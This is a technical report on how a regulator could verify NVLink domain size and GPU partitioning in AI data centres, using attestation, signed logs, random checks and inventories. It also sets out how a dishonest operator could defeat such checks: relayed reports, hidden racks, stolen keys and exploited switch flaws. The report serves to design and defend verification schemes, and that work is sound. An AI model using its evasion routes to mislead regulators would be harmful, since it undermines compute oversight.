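The opaque data field that Hopper GPUs already use for their neighbour lists could also hold a clique ID. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, a GPU derives its signing key from a secret in its hardware and measurements of specific firmware, so changing that firmware would change the key. The signature would therefore support a clique ID that the firmware reads from the GPU's own settings. If the driver supplied the ID, the signature would show only that the GPU had received it from the driver.

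Two racks can each have a partition 1, so a clique ID doesn't identify a partition on its own. The report also needs the cluster UUID or, better, the neighbour list from the same GPU. After a partition change, a GPU may report its old clique ID until somebody resets the GPU. If only seven GPUs report clique ID 2, their reports don't show whether the partition has an eighth member.

Signed clique IDs would be the most convenient for a customer checking its own partition, because the customer can query its own GPUs. A regulator that distrusts the operator would learn most from the switch chips. It could compare their routes with the clique IDs and ask for an explanation of any differences. A signed controller table would add the partition names and the unassigned GPUs, but it would be weak evidence as long as the operator can change the controller.

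Performance tests provide some evidence without new signatures. In its GB300 requirements, NVIDIA recommends that clouds test the number of NVLink connections and their bandwidth. A fast transfer between two GPUs is good evidence that they can communicate over NVLink at that moment. But a tester can't measure transfers to GPUs it can't access, so these tests can't show that a partition has no other members.

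Alpay and Alpay (2026) describe the nearest research prototype in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They ran a program on five rented GPUs to time how long each group of cores took to reach different parts of memory. On a B200, a Blackwell GPU, the 148 groups split into two sets of 74, and reaching memory on the other side took 30 extra clock cycles, which matches a package with two dies. The method needs no key from NVIDIA and could help a verifier apply a rule that counts dies. The "topology" in the title is the layout of one GPU, and the certificates don't cover NVLink connections between GPUs.

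### A log of changes between checks

An operator could show a regulator a rack divided into partitions of 64 and 8 GPUs, join all 72 for a month, and divide the rack again before the next visit. A signed log of partition changes would cover the time between visits.

The log should be append-only, so that the operator can add entries but can't alter or remove earlier ones without detection. Each entry would record the time, the requester, and the members of each partition before and after the change. The controller would hash each entry together with the hash of everything before it, the way a TPM updates a register with SHA-384.

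At each check, a protected component would sign the latest hash, the number of entries and the verifier's nonce. The verifier would start from the hash it saved last time, add the new entries one by one, and check whether the result matches the signed value. If the operator had deleted or edited an entry, the values would differ. The verifier would need to keep only 48 bytes per rack.

The 64-and-8 split would add between three and 75 entries, depending on how the administrator made it. The controller should write each entry before changing any routes, so that a crash can't leave a change unrecorded.

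According to NVIDIA, programs can already subscribe to notices from the controller when somebody creates, changes or deletes a partition, or when the discovered topology changes. The controller doesn't notify a program of partition changes it requested itself, so a logging program would have to be separate from the management software, or it would miss that software's changes. The notices are unsigned, and they identify the partition without listing its GPUs.

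In its cloud requirements, NVIDIA also asks clouds to provide Fabric Manager and Subnet Manager logs for each NVLink domain, normally within 120 seconds, and to keep audit logs of administrative actions for at least 30 days. High-risk actions need approval from two people. These rules make careless or unauthorised changes easier to trace. But they don't require the logs to be hash-chained or signed, and a regulator that visited every 90 days might find only the last 30 days on file.

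Even a signed log would have gaps if the controller could stop without leaving a trace. Jobs keep running while it is down, so a log with no new entries doesn't prove that nothing changed. One remedy is for the controller to write an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened. Another is a counter in each switch chip that goes up whenever software writes a new route. If the counter went up and the log had no matching entry, someone changed the routes without going through the controller.

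### How often to check

Without a log, the verifier would have to rely on surprise. Suppose the operator breaks the declared partitioning for a fraction *f* of the time, and the verifier makes *n* checks at random moments. The chance of catching at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of time in violation | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
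| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

The verifier would need about one check every 13 days to catch an operator that breaks the rules for a tenth of the year. This assumes that the operator can't predict the checks or restore the declared partitions before it replies. The deadline for a reply must therefore be shorter than the time needed to change the partitions and reset the GPUs. NVIDIA doesn't publish that time, so someone would have to measure it on a real rack.

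With a reliable log, checks could be much less frequent, because each one would cover the whole period since the last. Collecting the log weekly and making a few surprise hardware checks each year might be reasonable. The main reason to collect the log weekly would be to notice early if it was broken, since the verifier can't reconstruct entries that the controller never wrote.

Checks of domain size could follow the same schedule. Changing the size requires moving trays or cables, which is harder to do and undo than changing settings. The log should still record every GPU that appears or disappears, because the controller detects those events anyway.

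### Proving the count without revealing identifiers

A full statement would contain commercially sensitive information. Permanent GPU identifiers would let a reader follow the same hardware from one customer or data centre to another, and partition sizes could reveal how much each customer rents. Sun and colleagues warn about this kind of tracking and recommend that only authorised verifiers receive the full evidence, while everyone else gets the result.

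A trusted verifier is also the simplest solution for an NVLink domain. It would examine all 90 reports and sign a short result, such as "72 GPUs in the domain, largest partition 64". The regulator would have to trust the verifier, and the operator would have to trust it with the identifiers.

Temporary identifiers would let the verifier do the link check without learning the permanent ones. Each device would replace every identifier in its report with a tag:

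tag = hash(secret ‖ nonce ‖ identifier)

The same GPU would get the same tag in its own report and in all 18 switch reports, so the two ends of each link would still match. A new nonce would give it a different tag at the next check. Because the verifier wouldn't know the secret, it couldn't identify GPUs by hashing a list of known identifiers and looking for matches. The verifier would need to use the same nonce for all of an operator's racks and confirm that the racks all use the same secret. Otherwise, the operator could present one GPU in two racks under different tags.

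The devices would have to create these tags themselves, since any change by the operator would break the signatures. They would also need a different way to sign, because a normal certificate identifies the device. Group signatures would work in principle, since they let a verifier confirm that a genuine device signed a report without learning which one. NVIDIA documents neither feature. Its cloud requirements do allow operators to provide disguised identifiers in place of ordinary serial numbers, but these stay the same over time, so a customer can still track the device.

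A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Certification and Efficient Proofs of Committed Topology Graphs* (Gross, 2014) describes a version for computing infrastructure. An auditor signs a hidden copy of the network's graph, and the operator can then prove facts about its partitions, connections or isolation without showing the graph to anyone else. An NVLink version would also need a way to prove the number of GPUs. The method would suit an operator that answers to several regulators and customers, since one audit could support a different proof for each. But the auditor would have to sign a new graph after every change, so the method is better for proving a domain's size than for proving partitions that change every week.

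## How such a statement could be false or incomplete

A signed statement of domain size could contain a false entry, or it could describe every listed device accurately but omit others. The link check and the change log would catch some of these failures. No such statement is in use, so most of the cases below are inferences from NVIDIA's documents, published flaws and security research on its GPUs.

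### Genuine reports from the wrong device or place

An operator could answer a regulator's request with a genuine report from a different device. In a relay, the operator passes the regulator's nonce to a device elsewhere and returns that device's reply. In a substitution, the operator submits one device's report as if it came from another. Either way, the report has a valid signature and a fresh nonce. Nertney and Gilson include both attacks among the problems that NVIDIA and the rest of the industry still have to solve.

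The link check would catch an operator who substituted a single device, because the devices around it would list a different neighbour. It wouldn't catch one who relayed all of a rack's requests to another rack. Suppose an operator has promised to divide rack A into one partition of 64 GPUs and one of eight, but runs all 72 together. It also has an undeclared rack B, which it has divided as promised. If the operator sends every request for A to B, all 90 reports come from B and every link matches, so the regulator gets a statement that is accurate for B but not for A.

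Response times are a weak defence against relayed attestation requests. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre per millisecond, so a relay to a site 100 kilometres away adds about one millisecond to the round trip. A switch tray handles an attestation request as a background task, and if the time for that task varied by ten milliseconds, the regulator couldn't rule out a device 1,000 kilometres away. A relay between two halls on the same site would add almost no delay.

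A better defence is to tie the report to the connection that carries it. The security company CENSUS did this on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, as described in its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The machine created a new certificate for encrypted connections, and the CPU's signed report included a hash of that certificate. The client then requested the GPU's report over a connection that used the same certificate, so it could verify that it was still connected to the machine that had produced the CPU report.

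In this method, the machine itself generated the nonce for the GPU's report, so the client had to trust the machine's software to request a new report from its own GPU. The method also can't show which building the machine is in.

To verify the rack's location, the regulator needs to see it. An inspector who had recorded the devices' certificates at installation could later choose a compute tray and ask the operator to disconnect it during a maintenance window. If the statement describes the rack being inspected, the GPU count should fall from 72 to 68, and the four missing GPUs should be the ones in that tray. The operator could still make the same change to a second rack at the same time, but only if it knew in advance that this would be necessary.

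### An operator who controls the controller

The operator administers the NMX-Controller, so a copy of its unsigned GPU list is no more reliable than a form the operator filled in.

Signed port lists from the switch chips would expose a false GPU count, and signed routes would expose a false partition table.

Even if NVIDIA stopped the operator from modifying the controller's software, the controller would still accept the operator's settings. The operator could also turn the controller off, delay a reply or report a fault. Signatures don't prevent any of these.

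NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing treats the operator as a possible attacker. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model that includes a cloud administrator who can change the GPU's settings, replace its firmware or move it to another virtual machine. But the aim is to protect a customer's data on the GPU, and the threat model leaves out attacks that only make a GPU unavailable, such as removing it. NVIDIA can reasonably ignore these attacks for customers, who would notice a missing GPU at once. A regulator might never notice, so such attacks are one of the main ways to deceive a regulator.

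### Flaws in switch and management software

Someone other than the operator could also alter the records by exploiting a software flaw. NVIDIA published several relevant flaws in 2025 and 2026:

| Published | Part | Flaw | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | LS10 switch chip | A wrong setting could let an attacker choose an unsafe level of debug access | Hopper servers |
| September 2025 | Management controllers | A server's main management controller could gain unauthorised access to a second one, the HMC | DGX and HGX systems |
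| February 2026 | NVUE, the switch's management interface | A user with few privileges could run an unauthorised command and gain more | GB200 and GB300 switch trays, among others |
| August 2026 | Remote login in NVOS | An administrator could accidentally enable a second way to log in | GB300 switch trays, among others |

The first flaw affects the chips behind Hopper's neighbour lists. NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025) gives denial of service as the possible result, and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes Hopper servers among the affected products. Neither record suggests that an attacker could forge a neighbour list.

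The second flaw, reported in NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), matters because attestation requests can pass through a management controller. A compromised controller could block a request or send it to the wrong component, but it couldn't forge a root of trust's signature.

The February flaw is the most serious of the four for a statement about partitions, since administrators use NVUE both to request TPM quotes and to change partitions. NVIDIA rated its severity 8.0 out of 10, assuming an attacker on a neighbouring network, and NIST rated it 8.8, assuming a more distant attacker (GCVE, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation two days after publication. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) covers this flaw and two others published the same day.

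This flaw also weakens the case for giving a regulator a login limited to attestation. On a tray running the old software, whoever held that login might have been able to gain much wider privileges, so an operator would have a fair reason to refuse to provide one.

According to NIST's *CVE-2026-24185 Detail* (2026), the August flaw could lead to unauthorised access if the administrator hasn't replaced the default password as NVIDIA recommends. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists a fixed version of NVOS for the GB300.

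An operator that already has root access gains little from any of these flaws. They would matter more if NVIDIA locked the controller to make its records trustworthy, because a dishonest operator could then regain control through a flaw that gives ordinary users more privileges.

A regulator that accepted statements only from trays with up-to-date software would have to take the operator's word for the NVOS version, because the measurements with published expected values don't identify it. Updates also don't protect against flaws nobody has reported yet.

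### A modified driver that passed verification

A user on NVIDIA's developer forum compiled and loaded a modified version of the NVIDIA kernel module, the part of the GPU driver that runs inside the operating system's core. The user expected attestation to fail, because the list of expected values includes a section for the driver. It passed. The user then asked the question that became the thread's title, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

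A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU measures and signs that firmware together with its built-in firmware and the state of its fuses. The driver itself runs on the CPU, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check it directly. CENSUS gives the same explanation in similar words, so the two sources may not be independent.

The report in this case was valid, and its measurements were all correct. The mistake was assuming from the name that it covered the driver.

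The same mistake could affect the GPU count. NVIDIA's documentation does not specify whether the driver supplies any of the identifiers in Hopper's neighbour lists. If the driver does, a modified driver could falsify the lists and the report would still pass every check.

The user and CENSUS both suggest measuring the driver as part of the CPU's attestation. On Linux, two features could help with this. IMA records hashes of files as the system uses them, and dm-verity detects changes to a disk image. But somebody would have to decide which hashes are acceptable for the whole software image. A customer protecting its own data can do this for itself, while a regulator would have to approve an image chosen by the company under inspection. A hash taken when the driver loads also wouldn't reveal later changes in memory.

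CENSUS found another gap of this kind: the attestation report doesn't include the "ready" state that a confidential GPU needs before it runs workloads.

### Undocumented parts of the GPU

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to work out how an H100 protects a customer's data. Only the system's kernel module was open source, so they added code to it that recorded its messages to the GPU. They filled other gaps from NVIDIA's patents and talks, and marked some of their conclusions as speculation.

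One experiment tested the firewall that should hide the GPU's control registers from the machine's operator. A program read all 16 megabytes of the register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, on one ordinary H100 and one in confidential mode.

| Result of each read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | The remainder | 99.78% |
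| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hid almost everything, but 1,042 locations still returned a value. NVIDIA hasn't published descriptions of most of them, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain what they do and why they need to stay visible. The experiment only read the registers, so it doesn't show whether an operator could use them to change anything.

Gu and colleagues also couldn't establish which processor inside the GPU creates the attestation report. NVIDIA's patents describe a component called SEC2, while one of its presentations points to another, the FSP. It is also unknown how SEC2 receives its firmware. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy harmless for users because both components are inside the trusted part of the GPU. It would matter more to a regulator that wanted to know how an identifier gets into a signed report.

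The weaknesses they did find mostly concern information leaks. For example, some message headers between the driver and the GPU aren't encrypted, so an operator could infer what kind of command the driver sent. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and did not demonstrate a forged attestation report. Their experiments covered H100 GPUs, so we don't know what a similar study of an NVSwitch chip would find.

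### Keys extracted by physical attack

A signature can't be trusted once somebody else has the key. In 2025, WireTap demonstrated an attack that extracts an attestation key from an Intel server processor by intercepting traffic to its memory. TEE.fail demonstrated this on newer Intel servers, and showed that stolen CPU keys could also undermine attestation for confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs.

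Neither group took a key from an NVIDIA GPU or switch chip. A GPU's memory is inside its package, where it is harder to reach, but NVIDIA doesn't encrypt that memory during use. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the package, which Gu and colleagues describe as highly impractical. That exclusion may be reasonable for a customer renting GPUs in a guarded data centre, but a regulator faces an operator that owns the hardware, controls the building and may have years to work on a spare device.

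The link check would limit the damage from a few stolen keys. In an NVL72, every switch chip's port list includes every GPU, so hiding one connected tray would require false lists from all 18 chips, and therefore 18 stolen keys. Inventing a complete rack would require 90 keys.

Evidence about partitions would be easier to forge, because each switch chip signs only its own routes. If a single chip still connected two partitions, a forger would need only that chip's key to hide the connection.

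Once somebody discovers a theft, NVIDIA can revoke the affected certificate. Its GPU verification process already uses an online service to check whether each certificate is still valid. An undiscovered theft would not show up in the reports, so inspectors might also want tamper-evident seals on the trays and records of the devices the operator retires.

### Changes made between checks

A statement could be true when the devices sign it but false an hour later. The signed change log is the main remedy, and random checks are the fallback if there is no log.

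If the leader switch tray fails and its latest log entries are lost, its replacement has to start a new log, which leaves a gap in the record. Such repairs are ordinary, but an operator could also use one to hide forbidden changes. Copying each entry to a second switch tray and sending the latest hash to the regulator every day would limit the loss to one day's entries if both trays failed. If an operator often lost the same day's entries on both trays, the regulator would have reason to ask for an explanation.

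### Racks that never report

Attestation starts with a request to a known device. If nobody knows that a rack exists, nobody sends it a request.

Suppose an operator declares 10 NVL72 racks but has 12. The regulator receives 900 valid reports and counts 720 GPUs, while the site has 864. Better signatures wouldn't reveal the other two racks, because the reports the regulator receives are already valid. The link check finds nothing wrong either, because each rack is a separate NVLink domain and no NVLink cable leads from a declared rack to a hidden one.

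The list of racks has to come from somewhere else:

- **Inventories.** NVIDIA and the companies that build the racks know what they shipped and to whom. Their records become less useful after a resale or a move to another site.
- **Inspections.** An inspector can count racks and compare them with the declared list, but only in the buildings the inspector knows about and can enter.
- **Power data.** A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so ten use about 1.2 megawatts at full load and 12 use 1.44.

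Power data is most useful for detecting hidden racks at small sites. Two hidden racks add 20% to the load of ten, but only 0.2% to the load of 1,000, and changes in cooling could easily mask an increase that small. An operator could also run 12 racks at 100 kilowatts each, which would draw the same 1.2 megawatts as ten racks at 120 kilowatts. The capacity of the site's electricity supply is harder to disguise and sets an upper limit on its power use.

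The scale-out network is another possible source, because a hidden rack that works with declared ones probably shares their InfiniBand or Ethernet switches. NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), a different product from the Fabric Manager that handles NVLink, manages InfiniBand networks and could supply a list of connected machines. However, the operator controls this list too. UFM also has flaws, such as the one in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026), which could let a logged-in user gain more privileges and run code.

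### Innocent mismatches and false alarms

Racks break down, and operators repair them. Many ordinary events would make a statement differ from the last one or fail a check:

| Event | Likely result | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One NVLink connection fails | 1,295 links, still 72 GPUs | A repair record |
| One GPU stops reporting but stays connected | At least 71 GPUs, with one more listed | A reboot and a new request |
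| A technician replaces a compute tray | 72 GPUs, four of them new | The old and new serial numbers |
| A technician replaces a switch tray | 72 GPUs, two new switch chips and a new domain identifier | The old and new certificates |
| The operator keeps eight GPUs as spares | 72 GPUs in the domain, 64 in use | A declaration that separates the two numbers |
| The regulator's expected values are out of date | Every recently updated tray fails at once | The current values from NVIDIA |

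A rule that required 72 working GPUs in every rack could fail a large share of racks whose operators described them honestly. In the seven-domain cluster in NVIDIA's administrator guide, three compute trays are absent and one GPU has no NVLink connection. The rule would fail between one and four of the seven racks, depending on how these problems are spread across the racks.

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when a regulator checks many racks. Suppose it checks 1,000 racks a week, one operator is cheating on one rack, and each honest rack has a 1% chance of an innocent mismatch. The regulator would get about 11 alarms a week, ten of them false. If a reboot and a second check cleared nine of those ten, the regulator would have two racks left to inspect, including the cheating operator's.

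Second checks give a dishonest operator time to restore the declared settings. The regulator should therefore keep the first set of reports and count how often each rack needs a second check. One failure is probably a fault, but the regulator should visit a rack that fails every month and always recovers within the hour.

Expected values can also be wrong in the operator's favour. In the GCVE record for the February flaw in NVUE, NVIDIA's entry lists 25.02.244 as the first safe GB200 version of NVOS, while NIST's entry lists 25.02.2452. The shorter number looks like a typing error, but a program that used it would accept version 25.02.2000 as safe, which NIST counts as vulnerable.

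The August fix has a similar problem, because AhnLab and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) both write its version as 25.0.2.4438, with an extra full stop. A program that searched for that exact text would reject a properly updated tray that used the earlier format.

Operators may also have good reasons to delay updates. CENSUS installed a newer GPU driver than the deployment guide specified, and the virtual machine crashed. Requiring the newest version on the day of release would punish careful operators, so a regulator would need to allow a grace period, during which some trays would run software with known flaws.

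### Dependence on NVIDIA

NVIDIA makes the GPUs and switch chips, issues their certificates and publishes the expected values. It also runs the services that report revoked certificates and supply expected values for GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates for an H100, from the GPU's attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate.

A verifier can guard against a false root certificate from the operator by keeping its own copy of the genuine one, as NVIDIA's verification process does, but it has no similar protection against NVIDIA itself. If NVIDIA certified a key for a device that doesn't exist, or approved firmware that misreported its ports, every check would pass. This could happen through a mistake, theft or government pressure, and NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in its customers being able to buy more GPUs. There is no evidence that it has done any of this.

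CENSUS describes a comparable problem with Intel, which can derive the private key that certifies a server's attestation key, and so could change a report and sign it again without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS calls this unlikely, but the design still depends heavily on trusting Intel.

Outside checks could reduce this dependence. A regulator could verify the original reports with its own software instead of relying on a vendor's verdict. CENSUS recommends comparing the verdict of Intel's online service with the original report, partly because CENSUS found a bug during its own tests. NVIDIA could also publish every device certificate it issues in an append-only log, so that auditors could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips NVIDIA made.

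Auditors could also check how NVSwitch firmware fills in a port list if NVIDIA gave them the source code and a way to reproduce the signed firmware from it. CENSUS did this with one of Intel's attestation programs. It compiled the program from public source code and got the same hash as Intel's signed version, which proves that the signed program matches code anyone can read. It couldn't do the same for Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines, because Intel provided no way to reproduce it.

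A laboratory could also buy a rack, move trays and cables, and check that the signed port lists change as they should. This test would catch design mistakes and crude attempts to misreport. It couldn't rule out a hidden function in the chips that stays inactive during tests, or show that a rack in an operator's data centre has the same chips as the one in the laboratory.

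## What domain size and partitioning would tell a regulator

A complete and accurate statement of an operator's NVLink domains and partitions would give a regulator good evidence of how the GPUs in each rack connect to each other, but only weak evidence of how large a model the operator could train. A training run can use many domains at once.

NVIDIA (2026) says a company called Noetra will build a data centre in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs in Vera Rubin NVL72 racks connected over Ethernet. Tom's Hardware puts the number of racks at 382, which would hold 27,504 GPUs, so NVIDIA's figure is probably rounded. Each rack would report a domain of 72 GPUs, as would a single rack installed on its own. The regulator could add up the 382 statements to get the total for the site, but couldn't tell from them whether the racks were working together on one model or separately on different ones.

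### How separate domains train one model

The most common way to spread training across racks is data parallelism. Each group of GPUs holds its own copy of the model and works through a different share of the training data. For each batch, every group uses its data to calculate gradients, which are adjustments to the model's parameters. The groups average their gradients over the scale-out network, update their copies and start the next batch.

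Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate the traffic this creates for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta did most of the training with groups of 128 H100 GPUs, and a batch took about 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per gradient, each group has to send this much data after every batch, and receive the same amount:

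405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

A group needs about 131 GB/s in each direction to send 810 GB in 6.2 seconds. The network cards in one Vera Rubin NVL72 have a combined rating of 14,400 GB/s in each direction, so they could send that much in about 0.06 seconds. A Rubin rack would also finish each batch sooner than Meta's H100s did, but even if it were ten times as fast, the transfer would add less than a tenth to the time per batch. Real networks run below their rated speed and newer models can be larger, but the margin is wide.

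NVLink carries traffic within each copy of the model, and the scale-out network carries traffic between copies. An operator can add racks to train faster, and the domain size stays at 72 GPUs. NVIDIA advertises the Vera Rubin platform for clusters of a million GPUs, which would contain almost 13,900 separate domains.

### Training with little communication

A regulator might hope that racks without a fast network between them would at least be unable to train together. Research on low-communication training makes this doubtful. Scher and Thiergart review several experiments:

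| Method | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million parameters | About as good as ordinary training when groups shared updates only every 500 steps |
| OpenDiLoCo | 1.1 billion parameters | Slightly worse than ordinary training when sharing every 125 steps, and worse again at 500 |
| CocktailSGD | Fine-tuning of existing models | Compressed gradients 117-fold without hurting performance |
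| SWARM | 1 billion parameters | Good use of the GPUs over connections of 500 megabits per second (Mb/s) |

From these results, they estimate that groups could share updates 100 times less often and make each update 100 times smaller, which together would cut traffic 10,000-fold. The Llama example would then need 13.1 megabytes per second (about 105 megabits per second), which some home internet connections can provide.

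Scher and Thiergart call this a rough estimate, and it probably overstates how well the methods work. The two savings might not simply multiply, the compression result comes from fine-tuning, and the models in the table with a stated size are hundreds of times smaller than Llama 405B. But all of these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so current methods may do better.

If the estimate is even close, two racks in different cities could contribute to the same training run, so the size of the largest domain wouldn't give an upper limit on the size of a run. A regulator that wanted to limit the size of training runs would need to count GPUs across sites and find out what they were being used for.

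### What a large domain is good for

Domain size matters more for running a finished model (inference). The first reason is memory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 405B takes up 810 GB, which doesn't fit in the 640 GB of a server with eight H100s. An operator can compress the model or spread it over two servers, but larger models need more GPUs, and those GPUs have to exchange data for every word they produce.

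The second reason applies to mixture-of-experts models. Suppose such a model has 256 specialised sub-networks, or experts, in each layer. Spreading them over 64 GPUs instead of eight cuts the number each GPU holds per layer from 32 to four, which leaves more memory for users' requests and less data for the GPU to read at each step. But each piece of text then has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back at every layer.

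If 72 GPUs sit in nine eight-GPU servers and the text is equally likely to go to any GPU, 64 out of 72 transfers, or 89%, cross the slower network between servers. In one NVL72, all transfers stay on NVLink.

NVIDIA claims that a GB200 NVL72 delivers up to three times the inference performance of B200 GPUs in eight-GPU domains. Both systems use Blackwell GPUs and the same generation of NVLink, so this comparison isolates the effect of domain size much better than NVIDIA's older 30-fold claim. But the figure comes from the seller, and the footnote doesn't name the model or the settings.

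If this claim holds up, a regulator would need to know the domain size as well as the number of GPUs to estimate how many users an operator could serve. In the best case for the NVL72, 72 GPUs in one domain could serve as many users as 216 GPUs in small servers.

Some training methods benefit too. Tensor parallelism splits calculations within a layer across several GPUs, which must combine their results before the next layer can start. Developers usually keep this traffic on NVLink. Mixture-of-experts models also send text between experts during training, for the same reasons as in inference. A larger domain gives developers more freedom in dividing up a model, but they can train very large models on domains of eight GPUs, as the history of US export rules shows.

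### Confirming a declared inventory of racks

Noetra might have to prove to a regulator that it has the 382 racks it declared. It could provide 382 statements, each listing different GPUs and switch chips, and the regulator could confirm a total of 27,504 GPUs.

Signed reports from individual GPUs could confirm the same total without any information about NVLink. The domain statements would also show how the GPUs are grouped. If they showed 68 GPUs instead of 72 in each of 20 racks, the regulator would know that 80 GPUs were missing, and from which racks. The regulator could then ask about those racks, where the cause might be routine repair work or someone removing trays and selling them.

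Grouping could also make it easier to check where GPUs are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses trusted servers at known locations. A server sends a signal to a GPU, the GPU replies with its signed identity, and the server measures the delay, which sets an upper limit on how far away the GPU can be.

Today's NVLink domains fit in a rack or two, so a regulator that located one GPU in a 72-GPU domain would know roughly where the other 71 were, provided that the domain statement was made at the same time. For the Japanese site, 382 location checks, one per domain, could replace 27,504. No published scheme seems to use NVLink in this way, and it would work less well once NVLink runs over optical fibre.

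The total would still be a minimum, since an operator can leave whole racks out of its declaration.

### Showing that a cloud customer stayed in its partition

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, issued a rule on renting AI chips remotely. The rule restricts data centres from giving remote access to companies headquartered in higher-risk countries such as China, Russia and Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Cloud providers may increasingly have to prove what a particular customer could use.

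Suppose a provider claims that a customer had only eight of a rack's 72 GPUs throughout March. A partition statement with a complete log of changes would be strong evidence that those eight GPUs could reach only each other over NVLink that month, because the hardware blocks NVLink traffic between partitions.

Domain size and partitioning wouldn't show who the customer was. Only the provider's records link a partition to a name, and if the name were false, a regulator couldn't tie the evidence to the real customer. The usual remedy is for providers to verify customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers such checks achievable in the near term but warns that a customer could spread its rentals across several providers.

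The customer could also rent eight GPUs in every other rack. On a site the size of the Japanese project, that would come to 3,056 GPUs, and the scale-out network could connect them all. Each partition statement would be accurate but would make the customer look small. To work out the customer's total, the regulator would need the customer's name for every partition on the site, plus the settings that separate customers on the scale-out network.

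Under the BIS rule as Tom's Hardware describes it, partition size matters little because the restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered. Partition evidence would matter more under a rule that allowed a customer to use some GPUs but not others, or that capped how many it could use.

### Finding domains above a permitted size

A limit on the number of GPUs in one NVLink domain would be the easiest rule to enforce with this evidence, because it measures exactly what the rule restricts. If the limit were 72 and an operator joined two 72-GPU racks, the links between devices would form one group of 144, however the operator described the racks.

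The rule is hard to justify. An operator that couldn't join two Vera Rubin racks over NVLink could still connect them over the scale-out network at a ninth of the speed per GPU. That would make some inference more expensive but would hardly affect data-parallel training. The rule might suit a regulator that wanted to make very large models harder to serve, but it would do little for one worried about large training runs.

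A fixed limit on the number of GPUs in a domain would also become outdated quickly. A Vera Rubin rack has twice the NVLink bandwidth of a GB200 rack but the same number of GPUs, so the limit would miss the increase. NVIDIA also plans domains of 144 GPUs, which would put a standard product over the limit. A limit on total bandwidth would capture the increase in bandwidth, but standard products would still eventually exceed it.

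No country is known to limit the size of an NVLink domain. The United States has, however, regulated how fast chips can exchange data.

### Export rules on interconnect bandwidth

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip fell under the main restriction only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for interconnect bandwidth. The bandwidth threshold was 600 GB/s for data moving in and out of the chip combined, not counting transfers to and from memory.

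Because a chip had to exceed both thresholds, NVIDIA could keep selling to China by reducing only the bandwidth. It made versions of its two leading GPUs with slower NVLink:

| GPU | NVLink bandwidth, both directions |
|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s |
| A800, for China | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 900 GB/s |
| H800, for China | 400 GB/s |

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) instead uses a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size, so the rule covers the A800 and H800 too.

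The H800 later gave a good test of the original idea. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, so slow connections should hold back its training more than that of most models. DeepSeek's servers had eight GPUs each, so the run used 256 NVLink domains. Its engineers wrote software that moved data while the GPUs were still calculating, to hide much of the delay.

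The cluster DeepSeek used for training is the best available evidence against treating domain size as a measure of training capability. A regulator with perfect statements from its servers would have found 256 domains of eight GPUs, each smaller than the 72-GPU domain of a single NVL72 rack.

Another US measure, an executive order of October 2023, came closer to counting what matters for training. It set reporting requirements for large computing clusters. As Ansari describes it, the threshold combined 10²⁰ operations per second with networking of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Each Rubin GPU has a scale-out connection 16 times that fast, so the Japanese site's 382 racks would have met the bandwidth test. The order relied on companies to report their own figures, and a new administration revoked it in January 2025.

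### The fixed-set proposal

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed chips with a built-in limit on their connections. Their paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes a "fixed set" of chips that can communicate with each other at high bandwidth but not with chips outside the set. A country could then export small clusters with less fear that the buyer would combine them into a supercomputer.

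One way to build a fixed set of chips would be to give each chip a list of its partners' public keys. When two chips connect, each would check the other's signature against its list. If both signatures match, the connection would run at full speed. Otherwise it would stay slow or closed. The operator of an NVL72 can change which GPUs may communicate over NVLink, and a fixed set would have to prevent this. It would also have to cover the scale-out network, because racks are ordinarily joined over that network and a limit on NVLink alone wouldn't affect it.

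Other sources support the export incentive. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define security and governance features that would exempt a chip from new export restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that such mechanisms could reduce the need for broad export controls. It also warns that researchers can't wait for a settled policy, because new chip features take so long to reach production.

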